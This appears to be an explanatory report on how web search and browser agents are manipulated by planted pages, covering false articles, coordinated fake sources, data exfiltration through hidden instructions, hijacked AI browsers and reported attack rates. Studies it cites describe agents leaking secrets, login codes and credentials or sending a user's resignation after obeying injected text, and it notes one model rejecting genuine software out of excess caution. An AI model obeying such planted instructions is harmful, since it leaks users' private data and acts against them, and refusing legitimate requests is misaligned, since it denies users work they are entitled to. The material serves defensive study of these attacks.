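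To keep models' prior knowledge out of the test, Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They wrote 587 questions that a model could rarely answer without searching. In half of the runs, the first search also returned, as its top result, a false article written for that question.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
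|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The true articles were still available and the agents could use up to 100 rounds of tool calls, but GPT-5 made hardly any extra calls to investigate the contradiction, averaging 6.61 with the false article and 6.45 without it. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable, although the sample was small and the participants knew that the world was invented.

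A page about a fictional world is probably harder for a model to judge than one about a familiar subject, which it can compare with what it learned in training. The pharmacist's question about a drug released this spring poses a similar problem, because the model has no older knowledge of the drug.

### Newer models and coordinated pages

The models in both of these tests are now old. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 mostly newer models on 44 requests for recommendations, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request, they chose a product or service to promote and replaced one or three of the top search results with planted pages. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended it.

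| What the researchers planted | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to recommend the product | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text presented as evidence for it | 2.4% | 0% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| A promotional search snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| One page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 0% | 11.4% | 27.3% |
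| Three pages that agree | 24.8% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 2.3% | 31.8% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, but pages that looked like good evidence often did. For Gemini 3 Flash, hidden evidence worked eight times as often as hidden instructions in the same place. Safety training that teaches a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not teach it to question the claims in a review.

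Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not recommend the promoted product in any of its 264 attacked cases. It often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. But Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 12.5% of cases, so a developer who switches to a cheaper model from the same company may lose much of this protection.

Claude Sonnet's caution also led it to reject genuine software. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-on skills for OpenClaw, a real software agent. With genuine search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or its skills. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When three planted pages promoted a fake skill, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill and gave the command to install it every time. Testing only the attacked cases would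 not have revealed Claude's false rejections.

Even failed attacks sometimes influenced the answer. When the planted pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the product still shifted noticeably in its favour. Asking the same model to check its work may not reveal manipulation. In the technology cases, the models rated the credibility of their own successfully manipulated answers at an average of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate judge gave them 0.30.

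The experiment assumed that the attacker's page already appeared in the search results, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed on the web. GPT-5.4-mini wrote most of the planted material, judged the answers, and was one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of the answers and reached the same verdicts. With only 44 requests per attack, a single answer changes a model's rate by 2.3 percentage points.

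### What makes a page convincing

A page has to seem relevant to the question, and a true page can mislead by seeming more relevant than it is. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to test questions so that their answers changed, then added factual documents about the changed questions to the search collection. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy on the original questions fell by an average of 5.9 points and by as much as 17.3. In the pharmacist's case, a correct page about a different antifungal could supply the wrong dose, and fact-checking the page alone would not reveal the problem.

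Models also respond to the apparent authority of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred facts attributed to government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The source names, circulations and follower counts were only labels on a table of facts, so a page's author could invent them.

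Technical detail can have a similar effect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models gave much more weight to a source's claim when it came with a description of its method and statistics. Impossible statistics worked nearly as well as valid ones. When given only the claim and asked to review its statistics, each model identified the specific flaw at least 76% of the time. As with the filter in SafeSearch, the models could detect the problem but didn't apply that ability while answering.

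Models can favor a claim that several pages repeat over one from a more authoritative source. When Schuster and colleagues showed models the same fact twice, attributed both times to one social media account, the models preferred it to a conflicting fact from a government agency. Attributing a single copy to two accounts had much less effect, so repeating the text mattered more than the number of accounts. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79.2% while preserving most of the model's original preferences.

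By contrast, extra copies of one planted page made almost no difference to the newer Gemini 3 Flash in Chen and colleagues' tests. Its failure rate did rise with the number of different planted sources, from 39% with one to 55% with two and 77% with three. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that newer models are no longer swayed by repetition. But they suggest that removing duplicate pages would not be enough protection, since an attacker can write three different pages almost as easily as one.

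Ranking determines which pages the model receives, but the position of the planted pages among the ten results had no significant effect on Gemini. This casts some doubt on Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that models trust the top result because it comes first. They hadn't tested this explanation by moving the false article.

### When several sources share one origin

Checking a claim against other sources sometimes helps. In SafeSearch, GPT-4.1-mini gave an unsafe answer about 74% of the time when it decided how often to search. Requiring three searches lowered the rate to 50%, and requiring nine lowered it to 37%. But the bad page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned clean results. A real attacker could also target the follow-up searches. In Chen and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched almost five times per question, more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet,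 but was less reliable.

Instructions to cross-check also helped only partly. Chen and colleagues gave three of the weaker models a prompt that told them to examine their sources, compare claims and watch for injections. The prompt lowered the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Comparing pages will confirm the attacker's claim if the attacker wrote all of them.

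Using several agents doesn't solve this if they all read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents with a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge who could see the original material. The agents' agreement looked like independent confirmation, but they had all relied on the same evidence.

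One response is to count origins instead of websites. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a test that traces each cited page to the evidence behind it and requires at least two separate origins. Ten news sites that repeat one company's press release would count as one origin. This should expose copied claims and pages that cite one another. But if one person posted three invented studies on three sites that look unrelated, the studies would appear to have three origins, and the text alone may not show that they share an author.

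Even when the origin is known, counting each source once can be wrong. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured this with abstract problems that have an exact answer. Two sources each produce three reports on a yes-or-no question, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. If reports from the same source make their mistakes independently, three that agree are worth three separate reports. If they are exact copies, they are worth one. Most cases lie in between:

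| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three that agree, in independent reports | Resulting probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

The last column follows from the fact that each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

Four current models attempted these problems with and without an instruction to count each source once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction, but following it gave them a root mean square error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna improved slightly even with independent errors, although it seldom followed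 the instruction closely.

The problems included how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on one another, which a search engine can't provide. Shao and colleagues recommend testing the instruction on each model with questions whose answers are known. For the pharmacist's agent, the test should include real studies that share some data and seller's pages that copy one another, because an instruction that helps with the copied pages may lead the model to discard useful evidence from the studies.

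## A company assistant that leaks documents through web search

If an agent can read both the web and a company's internal files, a web page planted by an attacker may get it to send those files outside the company. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg, measured how often such attacks succeed in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*.

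Their agent had one tool that searched an internal store, which held a secret about a fictional Project Alpha, and another that fetched the text of web pages. The researchers set up a blog post containing part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence and added instructions in white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary of the post, the agent followed the hidden instructions. It looked up the secret, wrote it into a web address on the researchers' server, and fetched that address, which left the secret in the server's log.

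The agent had permission for each of these steps. Nobody broke into the file store, and the user would see no sign of anything unusual, as Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* points out.

Despite the paper's title, the secret leaked through a page request rather than a search query. A query can also carry private data, but it goes to the search company, so whoever planted a malicious page wouldn't normally see it.

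### How often the secret got out

Rall and colleagues wrote the instructions in 89 ways and tested each in 12 versions, the original and 11 altered ones. That made 1,068 attempts on each of 28 models. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Attempts that sent out the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
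| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and four others | 0.0% |

On average, the 28 models leaked the secret in 7.5% of attempts, but Grok 4 accounts for much of that average, and 15 of the models leaked the secret in fewer than 2% of attempts. All 28 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is little help to a company choosing a current model.

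Even a low rate leaves some risk, because an attacker who found one text that worked could put it on every page. For Hermes 4 405B, 0.1% means one success in 1,068 attempts. The researchers ran each version only once, so they don't know how often a successful text would work again. They also sent the agent straight to the planted page, so the rates don't account for the difficulty of getting that page into search results. The agent had no defences beyond the model's own training, whereas a real product might add some.

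Some models may also have attempted the leak and failed. The agent had to find the secret, build a valid address and make the request. The study counted only whether the secret arrived, so a model that refused would score the same as one that garbled the address. If the smaller models failed because they lacked the skill, more capable successors could leak more often.

Rall and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it leaked the secret. Hermes 4 leaked it in 6.0% of attempts at 70 billion parameters and 0.1% at 405 billion, but Qwen3's rate rose from 8.2% at 32 billion to 28.3% at 235 billion. They credit the low rates of OpenAI's models to training that teaches them to rank instructions by source, with tool results near the bottom. The explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and models from different companies differ in many other ways.

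Disguising the instructions mostly made them less effective. The original wording succeeded more than 12% of the time on average, as did a version with only terminal formatting codes added at the front. Rewording lowered the rate, and converting the text to binary or emoji lowered it much more. Rall and colleagues argue that disguises could still help an attacker get past a filter, but their agent had no filter, so they couldn't test this. They also take the failure of Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits, as a sign that models now detect it, but the attack would also fail if the model never decoded the text.

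Several of the most effective templates had been public since at least 2023. The best ones worked on up to 30% of the models without rewording.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The attack requires an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who has collected dozens of such cases on his blog, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". He argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three. He considers stopping 99% of attacks "a failing grade", because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

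A law firm might have a research assistant that can read client files and fetch web pages. A client is planning a secret takeover, and a lawyer asks whether the deal is large enough to need a competition regulator's approval. The assistant finds the two companies' turnover in the files and searches the web for the current thresholds. One result is a commentary page where an attacker has planted a hidden instruction to reveal the offer price.

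The firm could remove the assistant's access to the client files. The hidden text then couldn't make the assistant leak the offer price, but the assistant also couldn't compare the thresholds with the client's figures, so the lawyer would have to do that by hand. The assistant might still see some private data, such as the client's name in the lawyer's question.

If the firm switched off web search, the assistant would still read untrusted text in documents that outsiders had sent to the firm, such as draft contracts from the other party, and it would miss new guidance from the regulator. Rall and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide instructions in an invoice or report already in a company's database.

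Willison considers the way to send data out generally the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI offers an optional setting for this, Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026 (Willison, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The lawyer could still ask about the thresholds, but the stored page might be out of date or missing. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off deep research and agent mode and stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse.

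Even then, a hidden instruction in a stored page could make the answer wrong. Data could also leave through connected apps. In company workspaces, the setting doesn't automatically switch these apps off, so a law firm's administrator would have to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises against letting an app write to any place where an attacker might see the content.

Most companies want to keep all three abilities, but they cannot rely on training or filters to catch every attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and claimed that the assistant was already authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked 50% of the time in a test with one particular user request. OpenAI says that filters on incoming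 text usually miss attacks this well developed, so providers also restrict what an agent can send.

### Only addresses already in the conversation

Anthropic's fetch tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters and opens only those already in the conversation, including any returned by tools that the developer runs. In the law firm, the second restriction would block the attack that Rall and colleagues tested, because an address containing the offer price would not already be in the conversation.

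An attacker can still learn something from which existing addresses the agent chooses to visit. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude's chat assistant to follow a series of prepared links, and the links it chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the prepared links only to Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. According to Willison, Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found on fetched pages. Anthropic's June 2026 developer documentation still listed addresses from earlier fetch results as permitted, so a firm building its own assistant should check which rule applies.

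A cap on the number of fetches limits this kind of leak but doesn't prevent it. If each page offers 32 links, the choice of links over five fetches in a row can distinguish about 33 million possibilities. That is enough to reveal a takeover price to the nearest thousand dollars, but far too little to copy out the contract. Anthropic lets developers set a cap but doesn't set one by default.

The rule also depends on keeping strangers' text out of the user's messages. Willison (2025) points out that many applications paste outside material into those messages. If the law firm's software pasted in an email from the other side, every web address in the email would count as supplied by the lawyer.

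Most of the legitimate tasks this restriction blocks require the agent to work out an address. For example, the assistant couldn't open a judgment in a court's database by putting the case number into the address, even if every judgment's address follows the same pattern. If it also can't follow links from fetched pages, it couldn't go from the regulator's index of guidance to a document listed there unless a search also returned that document or the lawyer pasted in the link.

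The rule also does not cover search queries. A query containing both companies' names and the word "takeover" would reveal the deal to the search company, even without an attack.

### Only addresses in a public index

According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT opens a web address automatically only if that exact address is already on a list of pages that OpenAI's own crawler has found on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address on the list is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the address is not on the list, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

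This too would stop a request containing the offer price. But an attacker who has enough pages in the index can again get information by seeing which of them the agent visits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who first reported such leaks to OpenAI in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement but says that leaking small amounts of data still seems easy. He suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in one session, which would make longer leaks harder. He also warns that a check protects only the products that use it, and OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps.

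The index and the conversation rule interfere with different work. With the index, the law firm's assistant could open a well-known page of the regulator's site from memory, a request that Anthropic's tool would block. But the assistant might get a warning for a ruling published this morning, which Anthropic's tool could open if it appeared in the search results. Private links, such as one to a shared folder of deal documents, should never be in the index, so the lawyer would have to approve each one.

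### Lists of permitted sites

A developer can also restrict the agent to named sites or forbid it to visit certain ones. Anthropic's tool accepts either list, though not both in the same request. A list of forbidden sites does little to prevent leaks, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes. If the law firm instead permitted only the sites of the regulator, the courts and the legislature, the assistant could neither read the planted commentary nor send anything to its author's server.

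The permitted sites must themselves be unable to pass data on, and this is difficult to guarantee. OpenAI notes that many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on only the first address can miss the real destination. Willison's collection includes several products in which a permitted site was the way out:

- The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which stores whatever a request submits to it. A planted email got the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form.
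- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers. Researchers got it to upload the user's files there, but to an attacker's account.
- Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data from Salesforce's agent.

Researchers demonstrated these leaks, and Willison doesn't report that criminals used them, but they show that a site's good reputation is not enough. Lists can also contain mistakes. An older edition of Anthropic's documentation warns that a domain name with a Cyrillic letter can look identical to the real one, and that a website may keep any data it receives in an address, even if the developer has a no-retention agreement with Anthropic.

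Of all these limits, a short list costs the most in ordinary research. The law firm's assistant would miss commentary by other lawyers, news about the target company and any foreign regulator that nobody had thought to include. (Some developers also use such lists to keep out unreliable sources.)

### Asking the user

OpenAI's system also tries to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The check covers searches as well as page visits in deep research, so it could catch the query that names both companies. OpenAI says agents are rarely persuaded to attempt such a transfer, but it doesn't publish figures.

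A lawyer who saw the offer price in a web address for an unknown site would probably refuse to let the agent open it. But she might not recognise the price if the agent had encoded it, and she might stop reading the warnings if they appeared too often. Willison calls the second problem confirmation fatigue, and OpenAI also cites the risk that frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings.

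False alarms would be hard to avoid in legal work, because legitimate research often requires sending out private information. To check whether the target company has been sued, the assistant has to search for the company's name, which it learned from a confidential file. An assistant working overnight would also have to wait until morning for permission or skip the search.

The law firm could instead divide the work between two assistants. One would read the client's files without any outside connection and report the companies' turnover. The other would look up the current thresholds, with access to the web but not to the files. The lawyer would compare the turnover with the thresholds herself. A planted page could still give the second assistant a false threshold, but it couldn't make that assistant leak the offer price unless the lawyer had typed it into her question.

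## AI browsers hijacked by the pages they read, and how developers responded

The law firm's assistant could reach only the files and web addresses that its developer had connected to it. An AI browser, or agentic browser, lets an agent work inside the user's own browser, where it can read the open page, click, type and move between sites. The agent has the user's privileges on any site where she is already logged in. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are complete browsers with a built-in agent, while Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension for Google's browser.

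Suppose the pharmacist asks such an agent to summarise a forum thread about the new antifungal while she is logged in to her email, the patient records and a drug wholesaler. With an ordinary fetch tool, an instruction hidden in the thread could change the summary or leak something from the conversation. In the browser, the same instruction could also make the agent open a patient's record, place an order or send an email. Anthropic cites this wide range of actions as one reason browser agents are more exposed. Attackers also have more places to put an instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and social media posts as well as ordinary web pages.

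### From a Reddit comment to a mailbox

Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing its own agent, tested Comet in July 2025 and published the results in August. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a Reddit comment that contained instructions for the agent. A spoiler tag hid the instructions from human readers unless they clicked on it.

The user opened the post, clicked the button for a summary, and did nothing else. Comet's agent then looked up her email address on her Perplexity account page and requested a one-time login code. It opened her Gmail, read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. With these, the attacker could take over her Perplexity account. Restricting the agent to well-known sites would not have helped, because the attacker used Reddit both to deliver the instruction and to receive the data.

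This single demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed. Chaikin and Sahib say the attack worked because Comet passed page text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. They recommend separating the two, checking each proposed action against the request, and asking the user before sensitive actions. They also recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, since an agent summarising a Reddit discussion doesn't need to open the user's email.

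Perplexity introduced a first fix two days after Brave reported the problem, but a retest the next day showed it was incomplete. A later version seemed to work, and Brave published its findings. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave later found similar problems elsewhere in the industry, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

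### Six agents and a rigged game

In June 2026, the security company LayerX reported that six AI browsers and extensions had given up login credentials while playing a game on a web page. The six were Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude for Chrome.

The page presented a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers to simple sums. Once an agent had worked this out, the page sent it to another address to copy some text. That address led to a private code repository where the user was logged in, and the text contained credentials for another computer. All six agents copied the credentials and submitted them to finish the game. LayerX had planted the credentials for the test, so nobody lost real data.

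LayerX says the false arithmetic led the agents to treat the game as a fictional world where safety rules didn't apply. That may be right, but the company doesn't describe testing an ordinary puzzle that ended in the same request. The user had asked the agents to win the game, so they may have treated the last step as part of their task, much as some models in Zscaler's sandbox paid for the fake software licence. LayerX also doesn't report how many times it ran the test, and it sells browser protection.

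LayerX notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, so its results are older than the publication date suggests. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the other three companies didn't reply.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers have a rule, called the same-origin policy, that prevents one site from reading another's data. According to the University of Washington, it dates from 1995. Two pages have the same origin only if their scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number all match, so the http and https versions of a site count as different origins.

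Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs. If the pharmacist has her bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the policy stops the malicious site's script from reading her balance. It also applies when one page contains another in a frame, as a news page might contain an advertisement. The policy doesn't stop the pharmacist from copying her account number from one tab to the other by hand, because she has chosen to do so.

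An agent can also copy information from one site to another without the user deciding to. It reads the first site, keeps the text in its context, and types it into the second. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injected instruction then acts like a script that runs on the agent instead of in the browser. In Brave's demonstration, the agent could read the user's Gmail, which no script on Reddit could have done.

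### What seven browsers allowed

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built simple test pages and asked each agent what it could see and do. The Atlas row describes its agent mode, in which it can act on pages.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads masked passwords | Types into pages for the user |
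|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in one mode |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read another site's content and write it where the attacker can see it. The first four products could do both, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the theft only on Atlas. There, a page could obtain the contents of a frame from another site, and a frame could obtain the contents of the page around it. The second kind of theft is more worrying, because sites with private data usually prevent other sites from displaying them in frames,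 whereas an email page might well contain an advertisement in a frame.

The researchers found no injection that worked on the other three products, but they weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. In one basic test, they asked each agent to do whatever the page said. Atlas did so, while Claude, Gemini and Comet refused. Those three relied on the model's refusal where an ordinary browser would have relied on the same-origin policy. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full prompt injection attack.

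Even without an injection, some of the agents mixed information from different sites in their memory of past chats. When the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, it combined answers from pages they had visited throughout the experiments. They suggest that a false phone number from a fake bank site could resurface in the same way, long after the agent had lost track of its source. They didn't test this with a false page. An expert agent with this flaw could read a seller's claim that a drug has no interactions and repeat it weeks later in an answer to a different question, with no link to the page it came from.

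Firefox was the least risky product and also the most limited. Its agent received only the text of the main page, and only when the user clicked a button. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say that nobody yet knows how to combine the abilities of the other products with this level of safety, and they advise people to avoid agentic browsers for now. (Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work through gifts.)

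### Applying the policy to the agent

One response is to make the agent obey the same-origin policy, as scripts must. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends this, and Wang and colleagues built a version called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with the page's origin and carries the labels over to any text the agent writes from it. If the agent is about to enter text into a page with a different origin, SOPGuard stops it and asks the user.

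Wang and colleagues first tested five agentic browsers and six models on artificial pages and a few saved copies of real ones. Data crossed between origins in all five browsers, sometimes with no attacker involved. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize a page and put the summary in a text box on that page. If the page contains a frame from another site, the summary can carry that site's data into the box.

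With SOPGuard, the rate of violations fell to zero, tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the agent completed about as many as before. But a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so in practice the protection depends on the user's judgment. The pharmacist would get a warning whenever the agent copied a patient's weight from the records into a dose calculator on another site, which could soon lead to confirmation fatigue.

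The rule also can't stop an attack that stays within one site. OpenAI describes a planted email that contained instructions for an agent to send the user's resignation to her chief executive. Both the instructions and the resignation were in the user's email account, so a check that compares origins would probably have allowed the attack.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI itself found the resignation attack, using a language model it had trained to attack the agent in Atlas. It trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed.

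OpenAI's attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the target agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the text, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI hopes its attacker will find weaknesses before outsiders do, because outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI says the attacker has found attacks that lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies human testers had missed.

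In the resignation case, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the planted email while working on the task, followed its instructions and never wrote the reply.

OpenAI then trains the agent on the successful attacks, so that it learns to ignore the injected instruction and continue the user's task. The company also uses these attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. A newly trained version had reached all Atlas users by December 2025. The method is well suited to preparing for adaptive attacks, but OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. An attacker trained by the same company may also miss methods that someone else would think of.

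### Confirmations and logged-out browsing

Atlas asks for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. It also has a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites, as Fortune (2025) reported when Atlas launched.

LayerX thinks its attack would have failed if the agent had simply asked the user before copying data from the private repository. Requests for confirmation also blocked many of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple attempts, but the two researchers cite earlier work in which users often failed to notice warnings or act on them. The security company PointGuard AI says in *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, its summary of attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome, that approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack. It adds that the research did not confirm any widespread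 exploitation.

OpenAI also recommends a logged-out mode for tasks that don't need the user's accounts. An expert agent loses very little by using it when the question is about public information. In this mode, the pharmacist's agent couldn't read her email or the patient records, but it could summarise the forum thread just as well. It could still repeat a false claim from the thread.

### Reported attack rates

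Anthropic has published more figures than OpenAI on attacks against its browser agent. In November 2025, it tested Claude for Chrome with an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
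| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards reduced successful attacks more than the better model did. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 lowered the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%, while adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4 lowered it to 2.0%. Training therefore only partly explains low rates in a finished product. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one did, so an attacker with 100 attempts would have had a better chance of succeeding at least once than the table suggests.

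By July 2026, Anthropic's reported success rate for browser attacks had fallen to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to the model's system card (the developer's account of its tests and risks). This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might face, a true failure rate of up to 2.3% would still be compatible with it at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also chose the scenarios and tested its own software.

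The same system card has results from a broader benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which allows comparison with other developers' models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
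| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5, so newer models are not always much safer. The comparison covers models rather than browsers, and a browser's confirmations and monitoring might stop some of the attacks that succeeded.

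An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, as a browser agent does, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. A company that sees an attack success rate of zero in a system card should therefore check whether the test resembles its own use of the model.

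### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares this formula's predictions with reported results. The results for Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan test come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
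|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are lower than the formula predicts, especially after many attempts, probably because the attempts aren't independent. Attacks succeed early in situations that are easy to exploit, and the remaining situations resist nearly everything, so further attempts add less and less. An attacker with 100 attempts still got through to Opus 4.5 more than half the time, although a single attempt failed more than 95% of the time. Safeguards lowered the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, but only to 57.1%.

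For Opus 5, the formula gives 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000. Both estimates are probably too high for the same reason, but the result for 15 attempts can't show by how much.

An attacker can also try one text on many users' agents. If 100,000 agents read an injection and the average success rate is 0.2%, the attack will succeed against 200 users on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the result for any particular text could be very different, because a text that works on one user's agent may also work on the next user's, and another text may never work.

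### Can anyone solve it?

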